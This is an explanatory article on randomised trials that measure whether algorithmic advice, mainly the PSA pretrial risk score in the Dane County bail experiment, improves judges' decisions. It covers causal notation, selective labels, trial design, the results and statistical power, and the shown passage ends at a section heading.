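# Randomised experiments to measure whether algorithmic recommendations improve human decisions

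## What does it mean for an algorithm's advice to improve a human decision?

Algorithmic decision support gives a decision-maker the output of a statistical model or a fixed set of rules but leaves the decision to them. Judges in many American courts see a score for the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Doctors get computer prompts about overdue tests, and some child protection agencies score the reports they receive. The output can be a number or a suggested action, and either counts as a recommendation, or advice, as long as the person is free to ignore it.

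An algorithm's advice improves a decision if the same judge, facing the same arrestee, would have decided worse without it. A randomised experiment can estimate this effect by showing judges the advice in some cases, chosen at random, and withholding it in others. Medical researchers have run such experiments since the 1970s, but they came later to criminal courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice, identifies a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first field trial of an algorithmic risk score with judges. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk score that judges see together with a bail recommendation.

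### Predicting well, being followed, and helping

An algorithm can predict well, and people can follow it, without a single decision getting better.

Prediction is the easiest of these matters to study because researchers need only compute scores for past cases and compare them with what happened. Simple accuracy is a poor measure because, if fewer than 5 per cent of arrestees reoffend, a tool that never predicts an offence is right more than 95 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore usually use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who later gets into trouble has a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review that found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including the PSA. These tools rank people better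 than chance but still put many pairs in the wrong order.

How often people follow the advice is easy to count, but it doesn't show whether the advice improves their decisions. Suppose that in 100 bail hearings a judge working alone would decide 75 correctly, while the algorithm's recommendation is correct in 80. The two disagree in 25 hearings; the algorithm is right in 15 of them and the judge in 10. When shown the recommendations, the judge switches to the algorithm's answer in 12 of the 25 disagreements. If the algorithm was right in all 12, the judge ends with 87 correct decisions, more than either would reach alone. If the judge switches in all 10 hearings where the judge had been right, and in 2 of the others, the total drops to 67, fewer than either would reach alone. In both cases the algorithm is equally accurate, and the judge's final decisions agree with it in 87 of the 100 hearings.

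So neither accuracy nor agreement shows whether the advice helped. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, observed that, with few exceptions, the debate over racial bias in risk scores had dealt with the scores' accuracy and fairness, not their effect on judges' decisions. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a predictive model in use works like any other policy intervention, so evaluators should ask what changes when an agency introduces it.

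### A bail hearing in symbols

Soon after an arrest, a judge holds a first appearance hearing to decide whether to release the arrestee until the case is resolved, and on what conditions. In the simplest version, the judge either releases the person on a promise to return or demands cash bail. The arrestee has not yet been found guilty, and Imai and colleagues describe a consensus that courts should avoid jailing people at this stage unless the risks of release are high enough. The two main risks the judge weighs are that the person will fail to appear in court and that they will commit a new crime.

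*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses four variables to describe such a case. Z is 1 if the judge sees the recommendation and 0 if not. A is the recommendation, 1 for cash bail and 0 for release. D is the judge's decision, coded the same way. Y is the outcome, 1 if the bad event (such as a new arrest) happens and 0 if not.

Z, D and Y record only what happened. To describe cause and effect, statisticians add potential outcomes, which are what would happen in a case under each possible course of action, including those not taken. D(1) is the decision the judge would make after seeing the recommendation, and D(0) is the decision the same judge would make in the same case without it. Y(0) is what the arrestee would do if released, and Y(1) is what the arrestee would do under cash bail. Leaving Z out of Y(0) and Y(1) assumes that showing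 the recommendation affects the outcome only through the judge's decision. This assumption, called the exclusion restriction, fails if a judge tells an arrestee about the score and that changes how the arrestee behaves.

Advice changes a decision only when the decision made with it, D(1), differs from the one that would have been made without it, D(0). If a judge sets bail as the algorithm recommends but would have done so anyway, the judge agreed with the algorithm but was not influenced by it.

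Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluate decisions by treating the hearing as a classification problem. The judge tries to sort people by Y(0), their conduct if released, which is also what the designers of the PSA set out to predict. A decision is correct when D equals Y(0), meaning that the judge imposes bail on someone who would have done harm or releases someone who would not. The two mistakes, needless bail and a release that ends in harm, need not count equally.

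This standard is clear but narrow. The law may require judges to consider other things, such as ties to the community. An arrest is also an imperfect sign of a crime, since many crimes go unreported and the number of arrests depends partly on how many police are looking. Both limits apply to a trial that measures Y by rearrest.

The human decides according to D(0) without advice and D(1) with it, while the algorithm alone would carry out A. The advice improves decisions if D(1) matches Y(0) more often than D(0) does, or if the mistakes are less serious. Whether A would match Y(0) more often still is a separate question. In a 2018 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a machine-learning model taking over release decisions and found that crime could fall by up to 24.7 per cent. That figure estimates the effect of replacing judges with the model, not the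 effect of showing judges its output.

### The outcome that nobody sees

All of this depends on Y(0), which is never observed for many people. Once a judge has set bail, nobody learns what that arrestee would have done if released without bail. The decision determines which potential outcome anyone can observe, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Some people pay their bail and go home, but their conduct then shows only Y(1), how they behave with money at stake.

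In a hypothetical example, a judge hears 100 cases, releases 70 people and sets bail for 30. Police later rearrest 14 of the 70. The court's records contain no other information about Y(0), and they are consistent with two very different judges.

| Group | Would be rearrested if released, Y(0) = 1 | Would not be, Y(0) = 0 | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 released (known from the records) | 14 | 56 | 14 |
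| 30 given bail, if the judge chose well | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| 30 given bail, if the judge chose badly | 3 | 27 | 27 |

Nothing in the files distinguishes the judge who chose well, and made 20 wrong decisions in 100, from the judge who chose badly, and made 41. The second judge set bail for people who were on average safer than those who went free.

Released people with the same age, charge and criminal history are an unreliable guide to how those given bail would have behaved if released, because judges see more than the files contain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. If a judge sets bail because of such things, a released person with the same file differs from the person given bail in a way that matters, and the estimate is wrong by an unknown amount.

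The problem also distorts how courts see their own mistakes, as the criminologist Don Gottfredson pointed out in his preface to the National Institute of Justice's *Judicial Decision Guidelines for Bail*, a 1984 account of an experiment with judges in Philadelphia. People notice and criticise the error when a court releases someone who then does harm, but no event reveals the error when it holds someone who would have done none.

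### Why courts with and without a tool are hard to compare

A court that wants to know whether a risk score works will usually start by comparing its own figures from before and after the score was introduced. John Goldkamp and Michael Gottfredson, who ran the Philadelphia experiment, rejected this design because a crime wave, a lawsuit over crowded jails, a new sentencing law or a burst of media attention could occur between the two periods and change bail amounts, detention and pretrial crime. The court would then mistake the effects of those events for effects of the tool.

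Comparing a county that uses a risk score with one that does not avoids the bias from changes over time that affects a before-and-after comparison, but it introduces bias from differences between places. The county with the score may also have more lenient judges, or a better office for reminding people of their court dates. Rearrest figures need particular care in both kinds of comparison because they usually cover only people who were released, so a court can bring them close to zero by releasing almost nobody.

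Much of the evidence on risk scores nonetheless comes from studies of this kind. In a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, Viljoen and colleagues found that the odds of incarceration were 0.63 times as high with a risk tool as without one, and the odds of reoffending 0.85 times as high. If the first figure reflected the tool's effect, a court that locks up half its defendants would lock up about 39 per cent with the tool. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence as low.

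Random assignment addresses this difficulty. If a coin toss decides whether the judge sees the score at a hearing, the toss is unrelated to the charge, the arrestee's demeanour, the crime rate that month or anything else, recorded or not. The hearings with and without the score will then be alike on average, apart from the score. This includes Y(0), so the share of arrestees who would offend if released, though unknown, is the same in both groups, apart from chance differences.

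Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that randomising the advice allows an exact estimate of the difference in error rates between the judge with advice and the judge alone. Neither error rate can be known by itself, because randomising the advice does not reveal Y(0) for any person given bail. The method also suits settings where the law requires a human decision, because the judge decides every case and chance determines only whether the judge sees the advice.

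### Forerunners

Researchers withheld advice to measure its effect before today's algorithms existed. In the Manhattan Bail Project, which the Vera Foundation started in New York in 1961, law students interviewed arrested people before their hearings and gave them points for family ties, work, residence and criminal record. Those who had enough points and whose details checked out became candidates for release without bail. *Evolution of a Bail Reform* (Friedman, 1976) describes the aim as more justice for poor defendants. At first, the project sent the court recommendations for only half of the people it considered suitable and kept the other half as a control group. Judges released 59 per cent of the recommended group and 16 per cent of the control group.

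That is a very large effect on decisions, and the later record suggests that most of the extra releases were right. By April 1964 judges had released 2,195 people whom the project recommended, and 15 had failed to return to court. If the control group was similar, most of the people judges held in that group would have returned too. The extra releases made it possible to see whether some people who would normally have been held came back to court.

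Early experiments in medicine tested reminders. McDonald (1976), in *Use of a Computer to Detect and Respond to Clinical Events*, reported a randomised study in a diabetes clinic. A computer searched patients' records for overdue tests and for abnormal results that called for a change of drug treatment, then suggested a response to the clinician. McDonald's *Protocol-based computer reminders, the quality of care and the non-perfectability of man*, published the same year, tested the approach in a general outpatient clinic. If a patient was taking a diuretic, for example, the computer prompted the physician to check the patient's blood potassium. Tang's 1999 commentary, *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*, describes the design of this second study. The computer held 390 rules drawn from the medical literature. One group of residents (doctors in training) saw the reminders for about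 two months while another group worked without them, then the groups swapped. Physicians took the suggested actions about twice as often when they received the reminders.

Other researchers soon took up the method. In *Effects of Computer-based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Clinician Performance*, Johnston, Langton and colleagues (1994) found 28 controlled trials in the literature from 1974 onwards. McDonald's result, however, concerns compliance with 390 rules, and it counts as an improvement in care only if those rules were right for the patients in question. That was fair to presume for reminders, which, as Tang notes, prompted physicians to do what they already meant to do, but it is much less safe to presume that a risk score is right when it contradicts a judge.

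The Philadelphia experiment came closest to the later court trials. Goldkamp and Gottfredson worked with the city's Municipal Court to build a grid of 75 cells, with 15 levels of charge severity and 5 levels of statistical risk. Each cell contained a recommendation, either release without cash or a range of bail, and a judge could depart from it by noting a reason. The researchers randomly chose 8 of the court's 22 judges to use the guidelines and 8 to continue as before, and collected about 120 cases from each judge between January 1981 and March 1982. They randomised judges rather than cases because a judge who had learned the guidelines would probably remember them in cases meant to be decided without them.

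The judges with guidelines stayed within the suggested ranges about 76 per cent of the time. Goldkamp and Gottfredson recognised that this figure alone did not show that the guidelines had changed decisions, since they were based partly on the court's past practice and judges might have agreed with them unprompted. In the more serious cases, where the grid called for cash bail, 65 per cent of decisions by judges with guidelines fell within the range, compared with 38 per cent in the control group, whose judges never consulted the grid.

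Judges in both groups released about 44 per cent of defendants without cash bail, but the guidelines changed which defendants were released. When the guidelines advised release, judges using them released 84 per cent of defendants, compared with 72 per cent among the other judges. When the guidelines advised cash bail, judges using them released 14 per cent, compared with 21 per cent. Bail amounts for similar defendants also became more consistent, which was one of the court's main goals.

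Conduct after release did not improve. About 13 per cent of released defendants in the guidelines group deliberately missed court, against 12 per cent in the control group, and police rearrested 10 per cent against 11. The rate of missed appearances varied from 6 to 19 per cent between judges, so 16 judges were too few to detect a modest effect. The researchers also excluded the cases of one guidelines judge who had misunderstood the procedure, so the groups they compared no longer fully matched the random assignment. The Municipal Court adopted the guidelines for all its judges in the spring of 1982. Its president judge, Joseph Glancey, justified the decision by saying that the guidelines had improved consistency and fairness while misconduct among released defendants stayed under control.

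## How is such an experiment set up?

Dane County, Wisconsin, introduced the PSA in April 2017 as part of a wider reform of its bail system. The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School worked with county officials to design a trial of it. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the trial worked from day to day.

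Each morning the jail sent a list of people in custody to two court employees known as assessors. They searched state and national databases for each person's criminal history and typed what they found into a program. The program used that history, the current charge and the person's age to calculate two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A second set of rules, the Decision Making Framework, combined the scores with the county's own policies to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires a promise to return but no money up front. It could also recommend a level of supervision.

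The hearings took place in the afternoon before a commissioner, the judicial officer who handles first appearances in Dane County. A session usually covered 20 to 40 people, at 3 to 7 minutes each. If the case number ended in an even digit, the assessor brought a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. If it ended in an odd digit, the program blocked printing and the hearing went ahead without the PSA.

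### Drawing lots with a case number

The court used an odd-even rule, which is simpler than a computer's random numbers, because it needed a method that could not break down. Confusion at a hearing might keep someone in jail who was about to be released. Staff often learned only moments beforehand which cases would come up, nobody in the county system had taken part in a randomised trial, and the researchers had no affordable way to check each case themselves. Everyone in the courtroom could see the case number, and the clerk usually read it aloud. If an even-numbered case came up without a printout, anyone could point this out, and the commissioner could hear another case while the assessor found the printout. Greiner and colleagues are confident that the court followed the rule in all but a handful of cases.

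Such a rule is vulnerable because people can predict it. A prosecutor who wanted the commissioner to see a high score might try to file charges when an even number was due. Imai and colleagues report that a clerk gave out the numbers in the order cases arrived, and that nobody else knew which numbers were pending. The two groups also had similar recorded characteristics, as they should if the numbers worked like a lottery. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises trial teams to document these matters, including who assigned the cases and how they kept upcoming assignments hidden.

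Some arrestees paid a standard bail and left before their hearing, so they were not included in the comparison. This did not bias the results, because nobody had yet used a printout in their cases, so it could not have influenced who left. Cases that drop out after the hearing are a bigger problem and one reason the trial took so long.

### Thirty months of assignment, two years of follow-up

After a practice period in April 2017, the county assigned cases by number from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. It extended the assignment period by six months because the first year produced only about 2,200 eligible hearings, compared with the at least 3,000 expected from earlier records. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a county memo, announced that staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020.

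The researchers planned to follow each arrestee for two years after the hearing. A shorter follow-up can give unrepresentative results, as two parallel trials in Iowa show. *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment* (Griffin, Greiner and colleagues, 2018) reported results within a year of launch because the foundation that paid for the PSA's development had asked for them early. By then the courts had closed 5,233 of more than 9,000 cases in Polk County and 518 of just under 1,200 in Linn County. Cases that close quickly probably involve lighter charges and people with shorter records, so the early figures weren't typical of the courts' cases. Griffin, Greiner and colleagues supplied the figures but declined to endorse them.

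Dane County's interim analysis had a milder form of the same problem. Greiner and colleagues left out about 240 cases with no recorded ending, some of which were still open. If the printout changed how long cases took, leaving out the unfinished ones would make the two groups differ for reasons other than chance.

Other things changed during this long trial. In May 2018, for example, the county began sending compulsory text reminders of court dates to arrestees under supervision. People in both groups received the reminders, so the reminders could not by themselves create a difference between the groups. But the results then reflect the PSA's effect in a county that also sends reminders, where that effect may be smaller.

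### Computing advice that nobody sees

The assessors also calculated the PSA in odd-numbered cases, and the program stored the results, so researchers know the recommendation A whether the provision Z is 0 or 1. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) call a tool used this way "silently deployed".

Researchers need to know what the algorithm would have advised in the control group's cases too, because advice can push decisions in both directions. The Philadelphia guidelines, for example, changed which defendants judges released but not the overall share released. Without that information, the researchers could not have seen this.

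Storing the recommendations also lets researchers measure how often the decision-maker agrees with the algorithm without seeing its recommendation. In the interim data that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, the two agreed in about 70 per cent of such cases, so most of the agreement in cases where the recommendation was shown is not evidence that it influenced the decision.

These comparisons work only if staff prepare the advice with equal care in both groups. Dane County's assessors could see the case numbers, so they could tell whether the commissioner would read the result. If they had searched the records harder when the commissioner would read it, the scores in the two groups would have differed. Calculating the score before anyone knows the assignment removes that risk. A trial also needs one rule for people who come back. In *Dane County PSA RCT Update*, a presentation to the county,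 Greiner and Griffin (2018) mention having to settle whether and how to recalculate a person's PSA between hearings.

### Cases, persons or decision-makers

Dane County randomised cases rather than people, so someone arrested three times might have a printout at the first and third hearings but not the second. The Lab chose cases for two statistical reasons. The PSA's designers had built it from data on separate hearings, and outcomes are easy to define for a case because researchers can count missed court dates and new arrests until it ends. However, a commissioner who saw someone's printout in March may remember it when the same person returns in June in a case assigned no printout. Imai and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing only each arrestee's first hearing in the study, which gave them 1,891 cases.

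The Linn County experiment randomised people instead. The last digit of an arrestee's identification number in the state corrections database determined their group, so they stayed in the same group at every hearing. It therefore does no harm if a judge remembers a person's printout from an earlier hearing, but the researchers must decide how to count outcomes for someone with several overlapping cases. Greiner and colleagues favoured this design mainly for places where software would both calculate the scores and assign the groups.

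Under either design, the same commissioner decides cases with and without the advice, and may apply what they learn from the advised cases to the others. This can bias the results, as a later section explains. Randomising decision-makers, as in Philadelphia, means that each one handles only one kind of case, but it requires many decision-makers. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials published between January 2023 and June 2026. In 69 per cent the researchers randomised decision-makers, in 19 per cent individual decisions, and in 4 per cent whole groups of decision-makers; most of the rest compared people before and after they received advice. The median number of decision-makers was about 100 in trials that randomised decision-makers and about 28 in trials that randomised decisions. Three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used made-up cases, which makes it easier to recruit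 people than in a working court.

Randomising whole groups, such as hospitals, is better when colleagues influence each other's view of the tool or compete for the same resources. If an algorithm recommends moving more patients to intensive care, the patients whose doctors see its recommendations may take beds from those whose doctors do not.

Dane County could hardly have randomised its decision-makers, because one commissioner conducted nearly all the hearings. Greiner and colleagues, who observed the hearings, report that Commissioner Jason Hanson conducted the "overwhelming majority" of them, and The Practice's *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017) likewise describes one commissioner who oversaw the "vast majority". Raji and Liu write that only one judge participated, which is not quite accurate: *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner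 and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the final report, refers to commissioners in the plural. The thousands of cases therefore give a good estimate of how Hanson responded to the PSA, but very little information about how another commissioner would have.

### What the printout contained and who read it

The assessors gave copies of the printout to the commissioner, the prosecutor and the public defender. The commissioner often encouraged the lawyers to frame their arguments around it or explain why they wanted something different, although the lawyers usually had only minutes to read it. D(1) is therefore the decision the commissioner makes when he and both lawyers have the score, and the trial cannot separate the effect of his own reading of the printout from the effect of what the lawyers told him about it.

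The printout contained information from the person's records as well as the algorithm's output. Hanson told the researchers that he began with the score for missing court and the record of missed dates behind it, then checked whether the person already had a case pending, which the prosecutor did not always know. He paid less attention to the recommendation on bail, because he doubted that it rested on evidence. So if the printout changed his decisions, the cause may have been the assessors' thorough search of the records. Ben-Michael and colleagues set A equal to the recommendation on bail, which Hanson, the main decision-maker, used less than the scores.

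A third group of cases, in which the commissioner received the criminal history without the scores, would have separated the effect of the scores from that of the history. The Lab planned a similar comparison in Salt Lake County, Utah, which already used a risk score. Greiner and Griffin describe a trial that would add the arrestee's interview answers to the PSA in randomly chosen cases, to test whether this improved on the PSA alone.

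Researchers also need to know whether decision-makers looked at the advice. The intention-to-treat effect compares cases by their assignment, whether or not the decision-maker read the advice, so a result of zero could mean that the advice was useless or that nobody read it. In Dane County, the commissioner usually mentioned the PSA when announcing the decision, and the assessor often brought it up if he did not. Where advice appears on a screen, the software can log each time someone opens it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends using such records to check that the treated group used the tool and the control group did not. Researchers should still keep the unopened cases in the analysis, because doctors, for example, may open the advice mainly for difficult patients, and comparing only those patients with the whole control group would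 undo the randomisation.

### The exclusion restriction

To state the exclusion restriction formally, let Y(z, d) be what happens when the provision is z and the decision is d. Each case then has four potential outcomes, and the assumption reduces them to two:

Y(0, d) = Y(1, d) for d = 0 and d = 1.

For d = 0, this means that an arrestee released on a signature bond would behave the same way whether or not the commissioner had seen the printout.

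Ben-Michael and colleagues support the assumption with single blinding, meaning the arrestee does not know whether the judge received the recommendation. The judge necessarily knows. Blinding comes from medicine, where patients who know they are taking the new drug may feel better for that reason alone.

In practice, arrestees in Dane County could find out about the study and their PSA. Clark-Bernhardt records that the county told defendants in custody that they were in the study. They attended their hearings in person, where the commissioner usually referred to the PSA aloud. This breaks the exclusion restriction only if the knowledge changes how arrestees behave. Someone who hears that the court considers them high risk might take more care to return to court, or might see less point in trying. Such effects are probably small, but the design does not rule them out.

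Supervision is a more serious difficulty. The commissioner decided whether to refer an arrestee to the county's pretrial services office, but rarely set the level of supervision. The office applied the level recommended on the printout in even-numbered cases and used its own judgement in odd-numbered cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues define the decision D as only the choice between cash bail and a signature bond, so D does not include this difference in supervision.

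Suppose, for example, that the commissioner releases the same 100 people with or without the printout. If the office chooses their supervision level itself, 30 of them miss court, but if it uses the level recommended on the printout, 25 do. An analyst who relied on the exclusion restriction would wrongly credit the commissioner with choosing better people to release, when the printout had changed only their supervision. The county could have prevented this by having the office set supervision levels the same way in both groups.

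The printout could also affect the outcome in ways other than through D. Judges who later reviewed an arrestee's bail could still see it, although few used it. The printout could also change the amount of cash bail, which a yes-or-no coding of D does not record. Recording the decision in more detail captures some of these effects but leaves fewer cases in each category.

### Naming the outcomes in advance

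A researcher who compares two groups on 20 unrelated outcomes, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, can expect about one apparent effect even if the advice does nothing. The remedy is to register the outcomes and the analysis before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick out a chance finding afterwards.

The Lab named its outcomes in The Practice in 2017, while it was still assigning cases. These outcomes included missed court dates, new crimes, new violent crimes and time in jail before the case ended. For the Iowa trials, Griffin and colleagues also published definitions. A new crime, for instance, meant an arrest for an offence punishable by incarceration.

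Researchers who register only a list of outcomes can still decide later how to define them and which cases to exclude. Imai and colleagues divided cash bail into small and large amounts at $1,000, partly based on the amounts in their data, while Danser and colleagues used $500. Either choice is reasonable, but a result that holds with only one cut-off deserves little trust. A full registration would fix the cut-off and the rules for excluding cases.

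### Is it right to decide by lot?

Judges in Dane County wanted to be sure the trial would not violate arrestees' rights to due process and equal protection. Public defenders worried that an algorithm would take over the judge's role. The Lab answered that the commissioner would decide every case and would be free to ignore the PSA. Harvard's ethics review board approved the experiment.

Greiner told Harvard Law Today that it is "quite a gut check" for a judge to let a randomiser choose which pretrial programme a person enters. The Dane County experiment demanded less of judges because it randomised only what information was available at the hearing.

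A broader objection is that courts should leave nothing to chance when a person's freedom is at stake. Harvard Law School's *Overcoming obstacles to experiments in legal practice* reports a response from Greiner and two medical ethicists, Glenn Cohen and Holly Fernandez Lynch. They argue that choosing at random between two options does the person no harm if nobody knows which is better, and they give a risk score at a bail hearing as an example. They add that a lottery can be a fair way to share something clearly helpful but scarce, such as a free lawyer. This second argument gives little support to the Dane County trial, because the assessors had already calculated the score in every case and printing it would have cost almost nothing. The defence of the trial therefore depends on the first argument, that it is uncertain whether the PSA helps.

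That uncertainty concerns the PSA's average effect, and an individual arrestee may view the experiment differently. Someone with low scores and an odd case number had a recommendation for release that the commissioner never saw. A defence lawyer could fairly say that the printout would have helped this client. The best reply is that the client received the kind of hearing everyone had before the PSA was introduced, and that the same rule kept high scores from the commissioner in other cases.

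Hanson himself was confident that the PSA helped. In December 2019, three weeks before the assignment period ended, he called it "the best tool I have" and said he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new crimes or time in jail. In his view, he was deciding half of his cases without information that would have improved his decisions. Danser and colleagues later found no significant difference in any of those outcomes, so his confidence would have been a poor reason to skip the trial.

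## What does a plain comparison of the two groups show, and how large must it be?

The most direct analysis of such a trial takes the average over the cases where the judge had the advice and subtracts the average over the cases where the judge did not. The difference estimates the intention-to-treat effect, and researchers can compute it for decisions and for outcomes:

effect on decisions = E[D(1)] − E[D(0)]

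effect on outcomes = E[Y(D(1))] − E[Y(D(0))]

Here E means the average over all cases, and Y(D(1)) is what the arrestee does under the decision the judge makes with the advice. Because assignment is random, each group's average estimates one of the two terms.

This comparison does not need the exclusion restriction, because it includes every effect of printing the PSA. In Dane County, that includes the effect of the pretrial office using the printout to set supervision levels. The comparison therefore measures the total effect on outcomes, which a county needs to know when deciding whether to adopt the PSA.

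### What changed in Dane County

Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 first hearings from the first year of data. The commissioner gave signature bonds in 705 of 943 cases without the PSA (75 per cent) and in 705 of 948 cases with it (74 per cent). As in Philadelphia, the similar averages hid changes in both directions. Greiner and colleagues, using nearly the same data, found that the commissioner required less cash bail when the printout indicated low risk and more when it indicated high risk, a mild but statistically significant shift. Bail also varied less in type and amount when he had the printout, and that effect was strong.

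The final results, which Danser and colleagues summarised in January 2024, confirm the pattern over the full 30 months. Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. The example they give is the group with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime:

| Decision at a new-crime score of 5 | Without the PSA | With the PSA | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% | −13 |
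| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% | +11 |
| Cash bail above $500 | 23% | 25% | +2 |

The first two differences are statistically significant and the third is not. So the PSA made the commissioner stricter with these people, but mostly by requiring small sums.

Outcomes, however, differed little between the two groups. Police arrested or cited people for a new crime in 28 per cent of cases with the PSA and 27 per cent without it. In the first-year data, the figures were 27 per cent with the PSA and 28 per cent without it. Small effects tend to change direction like this through chance variation. Danser and colleagues also found no significant difference in new violent crimes, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or measures of racial fairness.

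They conclude that the PSA "simply had no effect" on these outcomes, which is more than the comparison can establish. At the first year's pace, 30 months would yield about 5,500 hearings, or 2,750 in each group. With that many cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects compatible with the data) around a one-point rise in new crimes runs from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 3.3. The result rules out large effects in either direction. If new crimes had fallen by a quarter, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation of replacing judges with a machine, the difference would have been nearly seven points.

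### Why outcomes may have stayed the same

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their "best guesses": the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, and bail deterred hardly anyone.

Their evidence that the scores predict poorly comes from people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended. Among them, the rate of missed court dates rose only slightly from low scores to high ones, and the pattern was similar for new crimes. If people with high and low scores behave much alike, a judge who follows the scores only shifts bail from some people to others who are about as risky.

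This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the court's decisions affected the rates. People with high scores got cash bail more often, and many got closer supervision. Some spent most of the period in jail, where they had little chance to miss a court date or commit a new crime. All of this lowers the recorded rates for people with high scores, so the rates rise less steeply with the score.

Studies of the PSA outside Dane County report modest accuracy. Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Research Summary* (2021), from the project that publishes the PSA's scoring rules, gives AUCs between 0.55 and 0.68, depending on the place and the outcome. In a Kentucky sample of more than 168,000 cases, the AUC was above 0.64 for all three outcomes. Advancing Pretrial's *PSA research* reports AUCs in Pierce County of 0.61 for new crimes and 0.66 for violent ones, and lower for missed court dates. A tool this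 accurate could still improve some decisions, so poor prediction is unlikely to be the only explanation unless the PSA was much less accurate in Dane County than elsewhere.

The explanation based on bail starts from an estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrestees were deterrable, meaning, for example, that they would commit a new crime on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. The other 95 per cent would behave the same way whichever the commissioner chose.

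That is easier to believe because the bail decision is only loosely tied to custody. As Ben-Michael and colleagues point out, some people pay their cash bail and go free, while others with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration officials or another court have asked the jail to hold them. The first-year counts in Imai and colleagues' data are consistent with this. Of the people with signature bonds, 29 per cent were arrested for a new crime, compared with 30 per cent of those with cash bail of up to about $1,000 and 14 per cent of those with higher bail, many of whom probably could not pay. At a score of 5, the PSA mostly moved people from signature bonds to small cash bail, and the arrest rates for those two groups were nearly equal.

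But the commissioner did not set bail at random. If he required small sums from riskier people than those he released on a signature, equal rates would mean that the bail had worked. The 5 per cent estimate has the same problem because, as Imai and colleagues acknowledge, the data omit some of what the commissioner heard, such as whether the person had a job or family nearby. If this information led him to set bail for riskier people, the true share who can be deterred is higher than 5 per cent.

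The trial randomised the advice but not bail, so no randomised comparison supports either explanation. The bail explanation looks stronger because bail would limit the effect of any risk score, however accurate, and because simple arithmetic shows how small that effect could be.

### How effects shrink on the way to the outcome

Setting aside other routes such as supervision, advice can alter an outcome only if it changes the decision and the changed decision then changes what the person does. Suppose that advice changes 5 per cent of decisions, all in the same direction, and that each change alters the outcome with probability 0.2. The effect on the outcome is then 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, or one percentage point, which is a fifth of the effect on decisions.

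In practice, advice usually makes some decisions stricter and others more lenient, which further shrinks the measured difference between the groups. If the stricter decisions prevent ten new crimes and the more lenient ones allow eight, the comparison shows a reduction of two.

Imai and colleagues make this reasoning exact. They assume that stricter bail never causes misconduct, and call a case preventable if the person would commit misconduct under the lenient decision but not under the strict one. The reduction in misconduct then equals the share of cases that are preventable, multiplied by the increase in strict decisions among those cases. In Dane County, an estimated 5 per cent of cases are preventable. Had the PSA raised the use of cash bail in these cases by 13 percentage points, as it did among all people with a score of 5, the rate of new crimes would have fallen by 0.05 × 0.13,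 or about two-thirds of a percentage point.

To see whether a trial could detect an effect so small, researchers calculate its statistical power: the probability that it will find a significant difference if the true effect has a given size. The usual target is 80 per cent. For a yes-or-no outcome with base rate p and an effect of size δ, the number of cases needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

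where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With p = 0.27 and δ = 0.01, n is about 31,000 per group. Dane County, with some 2,200 eligible hearings a year, would need 28 years.

The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect five times as large needs only a twenty-fifth of the cases. A trial with about 1,250 cases per group could detect a five-point change in decisions from a similar base rate. A trial can therefore easily produce the Dane County pattern, a clear change in decisions with no detectable change in outcomes, even when outcomes have changed a little.

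With 2,750 cases per group, the same formula gives 3.4 percentage points as the smallest effect on new crimes that the Dane County experiment could detect with 80 per cent power. If low cash bail could deter only 5 per cent of people, the PSA would have had to move about two-thirds of that 5 per cent from a signature bond to bail to produce an effect that large, which no plausible risk score could do.

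Researchers can recover some power by focusing on cases where the advice is likely to change decisions. Suppose all the changed decisions in the example fall within an identifiable fifth of the cases, such as those with high scores. In that fifth, the advice changes 25 per cent of decisions and moves the outcome by five percentage points, so the trial needs about 1,250 such cases per group, or about 6,200 cases per group overall. This works only if the researchers specify the subset beforehand, using scores that staff compute for everyone. Searching for a subset afterwards makes false discoveries more likely. In the first-year data, for instance, Imai and colleagues saw hints that the PSA slightly increased new violent crimes among women. The data covered only 400 women, and violent crimes occurred in 6 per cent of all cases, so the comparison had adequate power only for an effect that would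 more than double the rate.

### When researchers randomise the judges

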